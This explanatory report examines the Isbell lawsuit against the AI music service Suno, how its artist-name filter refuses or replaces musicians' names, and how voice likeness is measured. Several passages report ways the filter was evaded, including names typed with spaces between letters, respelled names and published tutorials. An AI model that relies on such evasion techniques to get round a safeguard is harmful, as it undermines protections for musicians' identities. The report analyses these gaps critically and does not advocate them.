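# Suno's artist-name filter and whether it can stop imitation of singers

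## The lawsuit and Suno's defence

Suno is an online service that turns a written request into a finished song, usually with singing. The company, also called Suno, is based in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and co-founder Mikey Shulman is its chief executive. On 31 August 2026, four American musicians, led by the singer-songwriter Jason Isbell, sued the company in federal court, alleging that it exploits musicians' identities without their consent. Suno replied that it blocks requests for specific artists and exists to help people make original music. Much of that reply depends on the artist-name filter, which checks what a user types for musicians' names and refuses or replaces them before the system generates any music.

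### The service

To make a song, a user presses "Create" and types a prompt, the text of the request. The user can also add lyrics, upload audio or ask for an instrumental. The music model, a trained network that turns text into audio, then generates the song. WBUR (2026) described Shulman and a research scientist in the Cambridge office producing a rhythm by typing a few words (Afrobeat, flute, drums, 90 beats per minute). Short descriptions of this kind are style tags.

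Suno returns a title, a written description and a cover image with each song. Music Business Worldwide reported that the prompt "jason isbell" produced a song titled "Paper Bell", a description that placed it in "contemporary Americana", and a picture of a paper bell against a church and trees. Most of the plaintiffs' evidence comes from name-only prompts like this one, which contain a musician's name and nothing else.

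Anyone can try Suno for free. According to the musicians' *Class Action Complaint* (2026), paying subscribers also get full songs from the newer models, tools for building on uploaded audio, a way to save the voice from one song and use it in another, and permission to download the results and use them commercially. Music Business Worldwide reported that Suno raised more than $400 million in June 2026 at a valuation of $5.4 billion, after announcing in February that it had passed 2 million paid subscribers. *'Great music is made by people'*, an August 2026 opinion piece in TechRadar, called Suno the most popular tool of its kind.

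Suno replaces its models often, so a test on one version is only indirect evidence about the next. Version 5 came out in September 2025, version 5.5 in March 2026 and version 6 in September 2026, a few weeks after the suit began.

### The musicians and what they allege

Isbell, who lives in Tennessee, has won six Grammys. David Lowery, of Georgia, sings in the bands Camper Van Beethoven and Cracker, and led a class action against Spotify in 2015. Guy Forsyth is a blues musician from Texas. Eduardo Calle, of Florida, is a saxophonist who has played on more than 1,700 albums. His inclusion shows that the plaintiffs want to protect more than singing voices. They filed case 1:26-cv-14005 in the federal court in Boston. They allege that Suno has distilled the identities of millions, and they propose to represent a class of musicians in the same position as themselves.

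The 84-page complaint has 17 counts, none of them for copyright infringement. Most rest on the right of publicity, a state-law right to control the commercial use of one's name, likeness and often voice. The plaintiffs invoke the publicity laws of 14 states and Puerto Rico. They also sue under the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act, which they say requires written consent before a company captures a voiceprint, a set of measurements that can identify a person by voice. They want damages, Suno's profits from the conduct and a court order to stop it.

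This makes the case different from most of the others against Suno. Universal Music Group, Sony Music Entertainment, independent artists and European collecting societies are all suing it over copyright. According to Complete Music Update's *Latest Suno lawsuit accuses AI company of violating the publicity rights* (2026), Suno argues in the copyright cases that training on existing recordings is fair use, an exception within copyright law, but it needs a different defence here. A licence from a record company may not help either. Warner Music Group settled with Suno in November 2025 and licensed its catalogue, but the plaintiffs argue that a label's authority over a recording does not extend to the performer's identity.

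The plaintiffs argue that a musician's name works as a "retrieval key" in Suno's model, so that typing it produces a song, a description and an image that evoke the person. They fault how Suno built and sold the product rather than the user who types the name. They do not claim that any output reproduces a recording, and they say their case holds even where the imitation is poor. A blues-rock song titled "Guy Forsyth" might well meet that standard without sounding much like Forsyth.

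They allege that the filter lets many names through, that others get through with spaces between their letters, and that Suno's paid marketing partners have published tutorials on getting round it.

### Suno's statements, July to November 2026

Suno had begun to describe its safeguards before Isbell sued. In July 2026, hacked source code indicated that the company had scraped YouTube Music, Deezer and Genius to build its models. A Suno spokesperson responded in a statement, which Variety published on 15 July and the plaintiffs quote at length. The spokesperson said that Suno aims for "Original Creation, By Design", and so "we intentionally do not use artist names as a category of training metadata". Training metadata is the text that accompanies recordings in the training data, such as genre, title or performer. The spokesperson added that Suno has "detection filters" which "block or prevent"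 the use of artist, song or album names as prompts, and that it stops users from uploading lyrics or recordings that match existing works. The spokesperson's stated worry was music that "replicates other artists' existing work", which concerns the copying of songs, the issue raised by the hack, and the statement did not mention voices.

The chief executive went further on 6 August in *How We're Building the Future of Music Responsibly* (Shulman, 2026), repeating that Suno had chosen to keep artist names out of its training metadata because it wanted original songs, "not music that sounds like existing artists". That is a much broader aim than not copying songs. Shulman also wrote that "we've never allowed prompts for specific artists or copyrighted songs", and that when a prompt refers to one, "we remove the artist's name and redirect the request toward descriptive musical characteristics".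 In the same post, Shulman announced new audio watermarks and limits on downloads, and restated a rule against using anyone's voice or likeness without permission.

Suno gave the shortest version of its defence after the suit. Complete Music Update reported on 2 September that Suno said its purpose is to help people make original songs, "not to trade on anyone's name", and that it stands by its protections, "including blocking prompts for specific artists' names or copyrighted songs".

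In November Suno's lawyers gave the court a fuller account, saying that users cannot prompt the model with artists' names directly because the system translates a name into style tags (Klein, 2026, *Suno Asks Judge to Dismiss Isbell Likeness Suit, Citing First Amendment*). "Duran Duran", for example, becomes "New wave, Synth-pop, Pop rock". A company spokesperson also said later that month that the current models convert names into general descriptions of musical characteristics and do not allow direct imitation of an artist.

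Suno's statements describe two different things as blocking. In July and September the company said it blocked prompts, which most readers would take to mean that the user gets no song. In August and November it described replacing the name with tags chosen according to that name, so the user still gets a song. The plaintiffs reproduce on-screen messages of both kinds and argue that Suno moved from refusing names to replacing them. In both accounts, the music model itself never receives the name.

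### The case so far

Suno moved to dismiss the suit on 3 November, asking the judge to end the case before the parties exchanged evidence. Its lawyers wrote that there was "nothing unlawful" in using a musician's name to describe a sound, and they compared a prompt to a producer's request in a studio for "more of a Jason Isbell vibe". They relied on the First Amendment and on federal copyright law, which they argued leaves style free for anyone to use.

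Suno also raised narrower objections, according to the Korean news report *수노 상대 Jason Isbell 집단소송, 원고 4명서 20명으로…기각 신청도 불발* (송, 2026). It argued that the four musicians could not sue under the laws of states where they do not live, and that none of them represented a dead artist's estate, though some of the claims concerned dead artists. It also asked the judge to dismiss the biometric claim or pause it until an earlier Illinois suit, brought by the songwriter David Woulard in October 2025, ended.

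The plaintiffs did not have to win that argument, because they could amend their complaint. Federal rules gave them 21 days to do so without permission from Suno or the court, and they filed on the last day, 24 November. The amended complaint adds 16 plaintiffs, for a total of 20. Among them are the three members of the country group The Chicks, the techno producer Carl Craig, David Longstreth of Dirty Projectors, and Phil Elverum, who records as Mount Eerie. The widows of the salsa bandleader Willie Colón and the soul singer Sam Moore sue as heirs. The choice of plaintiffs addresses nearly all of the narrower objections. The new plaintiffs live in ten further states, so the group now has a resident in each of the 14 states whose law it invokes. One of the Illinois residents, Ike Reilly, states that he recorded vocals there.

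The amended complaint also covers version 6, which Suno says it built from scratch using only licensed music from partners such as Warner, BMG and Believe. On 12 August, in *Announcing a Landmark Global Partnership with BMG* (2026), Shulman had described the forthcoming model as Suno's first "developed with the music industry". The plaintiffs allege that they again entered every musician's name from the first complaint and that version 6 accepted them all. In *The Chicks Join Jason Isbell's Class Action Against Suno*, Costa (2026) thought this claim was harder to make than one about training data, and more significant, because it concerns the product people are paying for now.

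On 25 November Judge Angel Kelley denied Suno's motion to dismiss. The denial was probably procedural, although several headlines presented it as a defeat for the company. Houghton (2026), in *16 Artists Join Suno Class Action As Judge Denies Dismissal*, wrote that the judge denied the earlier motion "in light of the new filing". 송, relying on the trade outlet Digital Music News, likewise reported that the order refers specifically to the amended complaint, and noted on 26 November that the text of the decision was not yet public. An amended complaint replaces the original, so judges routinely deny motions against the original as moot. If that is what happened here, Kelley has not ruled on the merits of Suno's arguments, and the company can make them again in a new motion.

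In the copyright litigation, by contrast, another judge, Saylor, did examine the pleadings. Music Business Worldwide reported that Saylor found the allegations about how Suno obtained its recordings plausible enough to proceed, and left the question of what Suno had done for "a developed factual record". Even a similar ruling in the Isbell case would not settle whether names reach the model. That question depends on evidence, and at this stage a judge generally assumes that the facts in the complaint are true.

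### Four claims

Suno has not set out its defence as a list, but its statements since July amount to four claims:

1. Artists' names do not reach the music model, because the filter takes them out of the prompt.
2. The model was not taught artists' names, because Suno kept them out of the training metadata.
3. The model therefore does not imitate particular artists.
4. Whatever a song still has in common with an artist's work is style (genre, instruments, tempo and so on), and nobody owns a style.

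Suno's claim about training is only that artist names are not "a category" of its metadata. A name could still occur in a song's title or lyrics. The plaintiffs allege that training did pair musicians' names with their recordings, and they infer this mainly from what Suno generates when someone types a name.

The "therefore" in the third claim is this author's reading of the defence, and Suno's language is more guarded. Shulman wrote that the company's training methods "reduce the risk of unauthorized reproductions", and presented songs that do not sound like existing artists as a goal. The inference also assumes that a model with no names in its prompts or training cannot arrive at a particular singer's sound, which Suno has not argued in these statements.

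Each side has a fallback argument if the facts about the filter go against it. Suno's lawyers say that naming a musician to describe a sound is lawful. If they are right, it doesn't matter whether the filter catches the name. The plaintiffs say that even a capable filter would leave musicians' identities in the model's weights, the numbers it learned during training. Under either argument, the filter could matter less in court than it does in Suno's public statements.

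The two sides partly agree about style. The plaintiffs claim no right over country music, Americana or any other genre, and say that anyone, "human or machine", may make the blues. But they dispute that the songs contain only style. Suno's lawyers point to tags such as "synth-pop", while the plaintiffs say they hear the bluesman Buddy Guy's timbre, register and phrasing in a song made from his name.

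## The difference between a name, a style and a voice

The two sides could play the Buddy Guy song in court, agree about every note, and still disagree about whether it "sounds like Buddy Guy", because the phrase can mean several things. A song can use a musician's name, belong to a style the musician works in, or have singing that resembles the musician's voice. Something else, such as a picture or a phrase in the lyrics, can also call the musician to mind. These are easy to confuse because a musician's own records usually have all of them.

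### Four things that can come apart

A name is easier to separate from style and voice than they are from each other. Lynyrd Skynyrd's "Sweet Home Alabama" names Neil Young, but the singer doesn't sound like him.

Style means the features of music that many performers share, such as genre, instruments, tempo and manner of singing. A band can play Chicago blues without sounding like any particular Chicago blues musician. Style can even exist without a performer. *MMGenre* (2026), a benchmark for synthetic singing, included songs in various genres that Suno had generated without a human singer. An audio-recognition model's top prediction was the correct genre for 76% of these songs.

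A voice here means the set of features of sound and delivery by which listeners recognise a particular singer. It can appear in music very different from the singer's usual style. Desblancs, Meseguer-Brocal and colleagues (2024), in *From Real to Cloned Singer Identification*, collected 377 songs from YouTube in which someone had cloned a well-known singer's voice, often over backing quite unlike the singer's own music.

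The other signs need no sound at all. A single white glove on a poster is enough to suggest Michael Jackson.

*Bob's Confetti* (2025), a study of songs memorised by music models, used an AI judge to score "vocalist identity" (timbre, vibrato and delivery) separately from style (genre, production and instrumentation).

Imitating a musician means making new music that resembles theirs because it draws on their work. Someone can imitate a style, a voice or both. Copying a song is different, and researchers call it replication. *On the Human and Computer Alignment of Attribute-Based Music Matches* (2026) defines replication as exact or approximate reproduction of training material, including its melody, harmony or rhythm. *Ghost in the Encoder* (Vohra, Kyirong and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with a class studying Bob Dylan. Some students learn from him how to write imaginatively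 in many genres, some just memorise the lyrics, and some do crude impressions of his singing. Suno's July statement was mostly about the kind of copying that resembles memorising lyrics, while Isbell's suit is closer to a complaint about impressions.

### What makes a singing voice recognisable

Singing starts in the larynx, where air from the lungs makes the vocal folds vibrate. The rate of vibration determines the pitch. The folds also produce overtones, higher frequencies that sound along with the main one. The sound then travels through the throat, mouth and nose, which together form the vocal tract. The tract resonates at certain frequencies and strengthens the overtones near them, creating peaks in the sound called formants.

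Pitch range depends partly on the size of the vocal folds. It is more useful for ruling singers out than for identifying one, because a bass will not pass for a soprano, but thousands of baritones cover much the same notes. Genre affects which part of the range a singer uses, as in the high tenor singing of bluegrass.

Formants carry more information. According to *Neural and behavioral investigations into timbre perception*, the positions of the two lowest are the main cue to which vowel a listener hears, so they change with the words. The higher ones are more useful for recognising a singer. *New objective timbre parameters for classification of voice type and fach* places the third, fourth and fifth formants of trained singers in a band around 3,000 hertz (vibrations per second) and describes individual timbre as particularly evident there. But these formants also differ between voice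 types. Raising all three by 200 hertz can make a synthesised voice resemble a higher voice type, so two singers' upper formants may match only because both are tenors.

Timbre is what distinguishes two voices singing the same vowel at the same pitch and loudness. Formants and the strength of the overtones leaving the larynx both contribute to it. A voice sounds fluty when its upper overtones fade quickly and brassy when they stay strong. *Multidimensional Timbre Spaces of Cochlear Implant Vocoded and Non-vocoded Synthetic Female Singing* links this quality to singing styles and registers, so some of what people call timbre comes with the genre. Breathiness, the noise added by air leaking between the vocal folds, also varies with genre. A whispery sound that suits a quiet pop song would be inaudible in an opera house.

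Vibrato, the regular wavering of a held note, is less distinctive than it might seem. In classical singing the pitch typically moves by about 50 cents, or half a semitone. *Activity Patterns in Latissimus Dorsi and Sternocleidomastoid in Classical Singers* measured rates from 5.2 to 7.0 cycles per second, a narrow range for a group of singers. Width, or how far the pitch moves, may separate singers better. *Acoustic markers of emotional expression in professional lyrical singing* found similar rates but different widths, although the width also changed with the emotion being expressed. Vibrato also varies by genre, since some popular singers vary the loudness of a note instead of its pitch.

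Phrasing covers when a singer enters, which words they stress, how they slide between notes and where they breathe. Jazz singers commonly sing behind the beat, but Willie Nelson does it in a way listeners recognize as his. Accent depends on where a singer grew up and on the genre they sing, which is why so many English rock singers sing with American vowels.

None of these features belongs wholly to a genre or wholly to a person. Those that depend on anatomy, chiefly the upper formants and the limits of the range, are hardest for another singer to copy. Singers can learn the rest from a genre, though how each singer combines them remains personal. Tom Waits's growl, for example, is part of his voice even though growling in general is a style. The *Class Action Complaint* mixes the two kinds in its list of identifying features: pitch contours, formant structure, harmonic balance, breath dynamics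 and timing patterns.

### How software measures likeness

A singer-recognition model is a network that scores how likely two vocal recordings are to come from the same singer. It converts each recording into a vector, a list of numbers that describes the voice. In *Singer Identity Representation Learning using Self-Supervised Techniques*, Torres, Lattner and Richard (2023) trained such models on about 25,000 vocal tracks without instruments, using vectors of 1,000 numbers. In one version of the training, the model receives two short segments of the same track, sometimes with the pitch shifted or noise added. Training adjusts the model's weights so that the two segments' vectors point in similar directions and vectors from other tracks point elsewhere, without anyone deciding what each number should stand for.

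To compare two recordings, the software takes the cosine of the angle between their vectors, **a** and **b**:

similarity = (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| × |**b**|)

The top line multiplies the vectors number by number and adds up the results, and the bottom line multiplies their lengths. A similarity of 1 means the vectors point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles.

Suppose that a vector had only three numbers, and that a known recording of a singer gave (2, 1, 2), which has length 3. Here are three unidentified recordings, all with invented vectors:

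| Recording | Vector | Length | Calculation | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 4, 0) | 5 | (6 + 4 + 0) / (3 × 5) | 0.67 |
| B | (4, −3, 0) | 5 | (8 − 3 + 0) / (3 × 5) | 0.33 |
| C | (2, 2, −1) | 3 | (4 + 2 − 2) / (3 × 3) | 0.44 |

With a threshold of 0.4, A and C count as matches and B does not. If C is really a different singer with a similar voice, the software has made a false match. Raising the threshold to 0.5 would prevent that error but also reject any genuine recording of the singer that scored 0.45.

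Real scores overlap in this way. *Tutti* (2026), a system for generating songs with several singers, used a threshold of about 0.4 to sort its training recordings. Pairs of clips from the same verse, presumably by one singer, averaged 0.54 (standard deviation 0.20), while pairs from different singers averaged 0.28 (standard deviation 0.15). If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, roughly 22% of the different-singer pairs would pass the threshold and 25% of the same-singer pairs would fail it.

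### How often the software is wrong

Researchers usually summarise these mistakes with the equal error rate. They adjust the threshold until the share of different-singer pairs wrongly accepted equals the share of same-singer pairs wrongly rejected, and report that share.

Torres and colleagues got an equal error rate of 2.16% on recordings like those used in training. Their lowest error rate was about 12% on M4Singer, a collection of 20 Chinese singers, and about 30% on VocalSet, in which 20 singers use a wide variety of vocal techniques. The best speech-trained model they tested had an error rate of 0.28% on speech, but 36% on VocalSet. *Speech After Gender* (2024) found a similar problem in speech when it tested two leading models on speakers who vary their vocal texture. The error rates rose from around 1% to between 21.5% and 29%.

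These rates come from pairs of singers drawn across a whole collection, and most of those singers presumably don't sound much alike. Similar singers should produce more false matches, but neither Torres and colleagues nor Desblancs and colleagues give a separate rate for them. Some voices may also be especially prone to false matches. *ReDimNet2+* (2026), a speaker-recognition system, corrects for voices that wrongly appear close to many others. False matches also increase with the number of comparisons. At a false-match rate of 12%, checking one song against 1,000 singers would produce about 120 of them, so a match with Jason Isbell means little if the software could have matched the song to any singer.

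Instruments can also skew the software's results. Desblancs and colleagues trained one model on full songs and another on vocals separated from the backing. In the full-song model, a song's vector was slightly closer to its instrumental track's vector than to its vocals'. Such a model could easily rate two voices as similar because the backing is similar. This weakness showed in tests on cloned songs, where the full-song model identified only 13% of singers from a list of 800, compared with 70% of real singers from a list of 700. The vocals-only model did better, but its rate still fell from 81% to 33%. Genre made a difference even with real singers. When the vocals-only model chose from 1,500 singers, the right one was among its top five guesses for 86% of country songs but only 42% of electronic ones, probably because electronic producers process vocals so heavily.

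A more basic problem with using these models on Suno's songs is that they learn to judge whether two recordings come from the same person, and in a Suno song made from text alone, no person is singing. Their scores can therefore only measure resemblance, and a model can be good at identifying people without being good at measuring resemblance. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Automated Voice Similarity by Shifting from EER to Embedding Geometry*, compared speech models with listeners' ratings of how alike different speakers sounded. Across 35 combinations of model and training method, the correlation between a model's error rate and its agreement with the listeners was 0.07. When they forced one model to describe voices with only three numbers, the correlation between its scores and the listeners' ratings rose from 0.08 to 0.74, but the model became far worse at telling people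 apart. The results may differ for singing, but a low error rate doesn't guarantee that a model's scores reflect what people hear.

### What listeners can tell

Human listeners are the natural alternative, since a voice is by definition something that people recognise, but they have biases of their own. In *Listeners are biased towards voices of young speakers and female speakers*, people comparing two voices tended to say that they came from the same speaker. Singing is also harder to match than speech. In an earlier experiment described in *The Curious Case of Impersonators and Singers* (Stevenage, Singh and Dixey, 2023), listeners who had four options matched two sung clips correctly 63.7% of the time, compared with 79.4% for speech.

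Listeners are much better at recognising one person's voice across different clips when they already know it. In another experiment, listeners sorted 30 clips of two television characters by speaker. Those who had never seen the programme typically heard six or seven different people, while viewers typically heard two.

A fair listening test would therefore use people who know the singer and would hide the song's title and picture, which might give the answer away. It would also need control songs in the same genre, because a listener who says a blues song sounds like Buddy Guy may only mean that it sounds like the blues. Vohra and colleagues took a similar precaution with software by checking whether it could distinguish artists within a single genre.

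### Hard cases

Professional impersonators can fool people without closely matching the acoustics of the original voice. Stevenage and colleagues played 54 students speech clips of 12 celebrities, their impersonators and other celebrities of similar age and accent. Listeners did better than chance overall, but when they heard one clip at a time, they accepted four of the 12 impersonations as real more often than not. Yet on measurements such as pitch, hoarseness and the fourth formant, only five of the 12 impersonators were closer to their target than the other celebrity was. Several had exaggerated prominent features instead of matching them. Software might not detect that kind of caricature, so a low similarity score doesn't prove that a song resembles nobody.

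Some people also naturally sound like a famous singer without imitating anyone. Calling a Suno song an imitation therefore requires both a likeness and evidence that the model drew on the musician's recordings. Whether a soundalike is lawful is a separate question, and courts have considered who used the voice and for what purpose.

"Country" describes thousands of singers, but a narrow enough description may fit only one. Coelho (2025), in *The Artist is Present*, argues that detailed combinations of tags can steer a music model towards a particular artist without a name. The *Class Action Complaint* includes a borderline example, in which the name of Israel Kamakawiwo'ole, the Hawaiian singer and ukulele player, produced two gentle Hawaiian pieces with prominent ukulele. Many people would think of him at once, since the style has few other famous musicians and he may be the only Hawaiian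 ukulele player they know. But both pieces were instrumentals, so they share his style and cannot resemble his voice. If they had included singing, it would have been useful to remove the ukulele and compare the vocals with those of other Hawaiian singers.

A singer-recognition model can't assess Eduardo Calle's saxophone playing because it contains no singing. The plaintiffs argue that an instrumentalist's tone works much like a recognisable voice, through timbre, phrasing, attack and feel. That is plausible for players with a very personal sound, because a saxophonist shapes the tone with the mouth and breath. But Suno's description of a song made from Calle's name includes "ad-lib sax stabs between lines", which would fit a great many saxophonists. Showing more than a shared style would require listeners who know his playing to pick it out from that of other Latin jazz players. The complaint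 makes the same argument for Maria Schneider, a composer who leads a jazz orchestra. Her case is harder still, because other people play the notes, so any likeness to her has to be in the writing and arrangement.

A song can share a singer's images or themes without imitating the singer's voice. When the plaintiffs typed Michael Jackson's name with spaces between the letters, they got two songs called "Glovebox Moonwalk", with a white glove in the picture and both the glove and the moonwalk in the lyrics. These details point to hardly anyone but Jackson, so they are good evidence that some part of Suno's system connected the prompt with him, but not that the songs imitate his voice. Software trained only on text about Jackson could have produced the same words. Other signs are weaker. The plaintiffs concede that a blue bandana, which appeared in a song made from Snoop Dogg's name, does not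 evoke a specific musician by itself.

### A scale of likeness

These cases suggest a four-level scale that covers only the sound of a song. Each level needs stronger evidence than the one before.

| Level | What the song has in common with the musician | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Shared genre | Nothing beyond what many others in the genre also share | The genre, instruments and tempo match |
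| 2. Distinctive style | A combination of features that few other performers share, but not the voice | Listeners who know the genre connect the song with this musician more than with others in it |
| 3. Similar voice | Vocal features that resemble this singer's in particular | Listeners who know the singer notice the resemblance more often than in control songs, or the vocals alone score higher than those of comparable singers |
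| 4. Mistaken voice | A voice that passes for the singer's own | Listeners who know the singer, without seeing a title or picture, accept it as real more often than not |

For an instrumentalist, tone and phrasing take the place of the voice at levels 3 and 4. Names, pictures and themes should be noted separately, because they can accompany a song at any level. "Glovebox Moonwalk", for example, could carry all of Jackson's trademarks and still be at level 1. The Buddy Guy song would be at level 3 by the plaintiffs' account of its vocals, but it should be no higher than level 2 if Suno's lawyers are right that only style tags reach the model and that the tags convey only style.

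## How the artist-name filter works

Whether only style tags reach the music model depends on the artist-name filter, which Suno has changed from refusing names to replacing them.

### Refusing the request

Under the refusal design, the filter checked the user's text before the music model ran. If it found an artist's name, it stopped the request and displayed an error message. The *Class Action Complaint* reproduces one from a February 2026 YouTube tutorial, for the entry "foo fighters". The message began "Couldn't generate that", referred to the "artist name foo fighters" in the user's tags, and ended "please change your tags and try again".

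Refusing a prompt leaves little room for dispute, because there is no song that the name could have influenced. But users the filter stops by mistake get no song either. The refusal message also identifies the words that triggered it, which gives people who want an imitation a reason to keep rewriting the prompt.

### Replacing the name

By the time the musicians sued, Suno showed a different message to users who typed "taylor swift". The company explained that it does not reference artists directly, so "we've replaced your prompt with similar styles you might like". The styles were "Pop", "Country", "Country Pop" and "Synth-Pop". The plaintiffs show a similar pop-up for Tom Waits. Klein reported an example from Suno's motion to dismiss in which three genre labels also replaced Duran Duran's name.

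To replace a name instead of refusing it, the software recognises the name, finds tags that match it, substitutes them and sends on the new prompt. Accounts differ on whether the user has to approve the change. Complete Music Update described the tags as suggestions that a user can try as a prompt. But the plaintiffs say that when they typed the name of the salsa singer Héctor Lavoe, Suno rejected it and still produced a salsa song, with no new prompt from them.

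The plaintiffs think Suno changed the design because responding to musicians' names is good for business. They may be right, but replacing names with tags is also practical, since many people who type a name probably want music of that general kind, which tags can provide.

The tags leave out nearly everything particular to the musician. None of the tags for Taylor Swift or Duran Duran describes a voice or indicates whether the singer is a man or a woman. Swift's four would fit Kacey Musgraves about as well, and Duran Duran's three would fit dozens of British bands from the early 1980s. Fuller descriptions can convey more. *The Name-Free Gap* reports an experiment with a small music model in which artists' names had the strongest effect on the output, but descriptions without names recovered much of that effect.

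### How software can recognise a name

In its public statements, Suno does not explain how the filter recognises a name. The simplest method is to keep a list of names. The software converts the prompt to lower case, removes the punctuation and checks whether any run of words matches an entry. This is fast, takes little computing power and gives the same result every time, and the company can tell why it stopped a prompt. A list would explain why the Foo Fighters message repeated the matched name, but other methods could produce the same message. To replace names instead of refusing them, the company only has to store tags with each entry. Genre labels as plain as Duran Duran's could come from almost any music catalogue.

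A list has two weaknesses. Somebody has to enter every name in every form people use, and the software matches words regardless of their meaning in the sentence.

Approximate matching also catches words that are close to a name on the list. A common measure of closeness is edit distance, the number of single letters that must be inserted, deleted or changed to turn one word into another. "Springsteen" has eleven letters, so a word that differs from it by only one is almost certainly a typing mistake. But "Cher" is one edit away from "her", "chef" and "cheer", so a filter that allowed one edit for every name would wrongly block many songs. Filters therefore usually allow more edits in longer names. Altered spellings reportedly got past Suno's filter, so its matching was probably fairly literal when the plaintiffs tested it.

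A language model can instead use the whole prompt to determine whether the user is referring to a musician. It can distinguish a song "in common time" from a request for the rapper Common, and it can detect a reference that contains no name. It can also write tags for a musician who isn't on any list. But it uses more computing power for every prompt, and its mistakes are harder to predict. If it has little information about a musician, it may miss the name or invent a plausible style. A company could combine the methods by checking a list first and sending only doubtful prompts to the language model.

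All of these methods work on text. According to ArtistDirect's *Suno Launches v6 AI Music Models with Licensed Catalogs* (2026), version 6 also accepts audio, images and video as prompts, which need separate checks.

### Names that are hard to filter

The plaintiffs report that Suno accepted at least a dozen names in their normal spelling, across versions 4.5, 5 and 5.5. Some belong to musicians with a modest following, such as Jon Langford, a Welsh-born punk and country singer in Chicago. Others belong to Grammy winners such as Buddy Guy, Carly Simon and the gospel singer Mavis Staples, who ought to be on any list of well-known American musicians.

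Some of the misses are easy to explain because the names are made of ordinary words. Suno accepted "The Chicks" in two versions, but a filter that blocked "chicks" would also interfere with a request for a children's song about farm animals. Blocking "Buddy Guy" or "Less Than Jake", a ska-punk band, could cause similar problems. Ambiguity cannot explain the result for Carly Simon, so either the list had gaps or the filter handled her name without showing a message.

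The plaintiffs typed the rapper Common's legal name, Lonnie Rashid Lynn, and version 5.5 accepted it. Many musicians have several names that a list would need to cover, such as a stage name, a legal name, a band name, a former name, or a spelling with or without accents. The prompt for Eduardo Calle used "Ed Calle". Adding legal names to the list could also block private people who share them, such as a man named James Taylor who wants a song for his own birthday.

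Suno says that it also blocks song titles, but these are even more ambiguous, because almost any short phrase could be one. For example, when the plaintiffs typed "smooth criminal", the title of a Michael Jackson hit, version 5 accepted it, though they base no claim on this.

The plaintiffs argue that obscurity doesn't excuse Suno from filtering the names of the many thousands of musicians most listeners have never heard of. In their view, if a session player's name works as a prompt, Suno has already shown that the player's identity is useful to it. But filtering every recorded musician's name would be much harder than maintaining a list of a few thousand stars. The list would be enormous, and it would contain enough everyday names and phrases to cause many more false alarms. A language model might handle the ambiguous names better, but obscure musicians are the ones it is least likely to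 recognise.

A user can also name a musician without wanting an imitation, for example by asking for a song about taking a daughter to see Taylor Swift. A filter that stopped this prompt would detect the name correctly but block a request that doesn't ask for an imitation. If it replaced the whole prompt with tags, the parent would get a country pop song that wasn't about the concert.

The plaintiffs' lawyers chose their examples from dozens on file to support their case, so the examples can't show how often the filter fails. They do contradict Shulman's statement that Suno has "never allowed" prompts for specific artists, unless he doesn't count a prompt as allowed when the system converts it without telling the user.

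### What a 99% filter would let through

Even a much better filter would miss some names, and on a large service a small error rate can affect many songs. Casini, Cros Vila and colleagues (2026), in *Data‑Driven Analysis of Text‑Conditioning in AI‑Generated Music*, write that people use AI music platforms to create millions of recordings a day. They collected 101,953 songs that users of Suno and its competitor Udio made in 2024 and examined, among other things, how users mention real artists.

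Suppose a service receives 5 million prompts a day and 2% of them, or 100,000, name a musician. (All the numbers here are invented.) A filter that catches 99% of those prompts still lets 1,000 through every day. If each one produces two songs, as many of the plaintiffs' prompts did, that makes 730,000 songs a year.

The other 4.9 million prompts name nobody. If the filter wrongly stops just 0.5% of them, it makes 24,500 mistakes a day, which is about a fifth of everything it stops. The company could make the filter stricter, for instance by allowing more edits in approximate matching, but the mistakes would probably increase:

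| Each day | 99% filter | Stricter filter |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts with a musician's name that it catches | 99,000 (99%) | 99,900 (99.9%) |
| Prompts with a musician's name that it misses | 1,000 | 100 |
| Other prompts that it wrongly stops | 24,500 (0.5%) | 98,000 (2%) |
| Mistakes as a share of all the prompts it stops | 20% | 50% |

The stricter filter catches 900 more names but raises 73,500 more false alarms, or about 82 for each extra name. A company that refused flagged prompts outright would annoy many customers. Replacing flagged names with tags makes a strict filter more practical, because a customer who gets the wrong tags still gets a song.

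The 99% is also an average over prompts, so it is a poor guide to how well the filter protects any one musician. People presumably type the names of stars far more often than those of session players. If 99% of the prompts with names in them were for the same 5,000 stars, a filter that listed only those stars would reach 99% without protecting anyone else, including Guy Forsyth.

The plaintiffs treat the filter's misses as Suno's engineering choices, because the company decides which names to block, how broadly to match them and which known gaps to close. That is fair for Carly Simon, whose name would be easy to add, but less fair for a name like Common, where any setting will get some prompts wrong.

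### What a replacement proves

The plaintiffs regard the pop-up replacement message as an admission, describing it as "the system announcing that it, in fact, identified the musician". Replacing "taylor swift" with country pop does require a link between her name and her music. Suno responds that the system turns the name into a general description and that the music model works from that description.

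Both can be true, because different components may do the two jobs. A table that pairs names with tags can connect Taylor Swift with country pop without containing any of her singing. A music model might also have learned a singer's voice from recordings without learning whose voice it was. The pop-up is good evidence that Suno's software recognises the name, but almost none about whether the music model can imitate the voice.

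One of the plaintiffs' examples suggests that separate components chose the style and wrote the lyrics. When they typed "The Chicks" into version 5.5, they got country-pop with fiddle and female harmonies, which suits the band. But the lyrics ran "Chicks, chicks, you got me humming", as if the word meant women. Perhaps only the style component recognised the band's name. A single component could also have produced both the style and the lyrics, as a pun or by accident.

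The names that Suno accepted without a message are more important to the dispute. Moises, which makes another music generator, did not train its models on the names of artists, songs or albums, so the models will not recognise them, according to its help page *Can I prompt AI Studio with an artist or song name*. A prompt containing only a musician's name should therefore produce music unrelated to that musician. On Suno, "jon langford" produced punk-flavoured country, which is what Langford plays and not something anyone would guess from the name, so some part of Suno's system must have connected the name to his music.

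The plaintiffs argue that the music model made the connection between the name and the musician. They say the system breaks the prompt into tokens, which are small units of text, and the model predicts the audio that best fits them, using links between names and recordings that it learned in training. They point out that "nothing but the name went in", so whatever identifies the musician in the result must come from Suno's design. That argument holds for Suno's system as a whole, but it does not show that the music model made the connection. The plaintiffs also acknowledge that public information does not fully reveal Suno's steps. A language model could have turned "jon langford" into a description before the music model received anything, without showing the user a pop-up.

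A hidden conversion would also fit some of the newer evidence. Houghton reported that, according to the amended complaint, version 6 responded to the name of Franz Nicolay, one of the new plaintiffs, with accordion-led folk-punk. Tags could account for that and for the trombone salsa that came from Willie Colón's name. But they could not easily account for the salsa's lyrics, which included Colón's name, with its accent.

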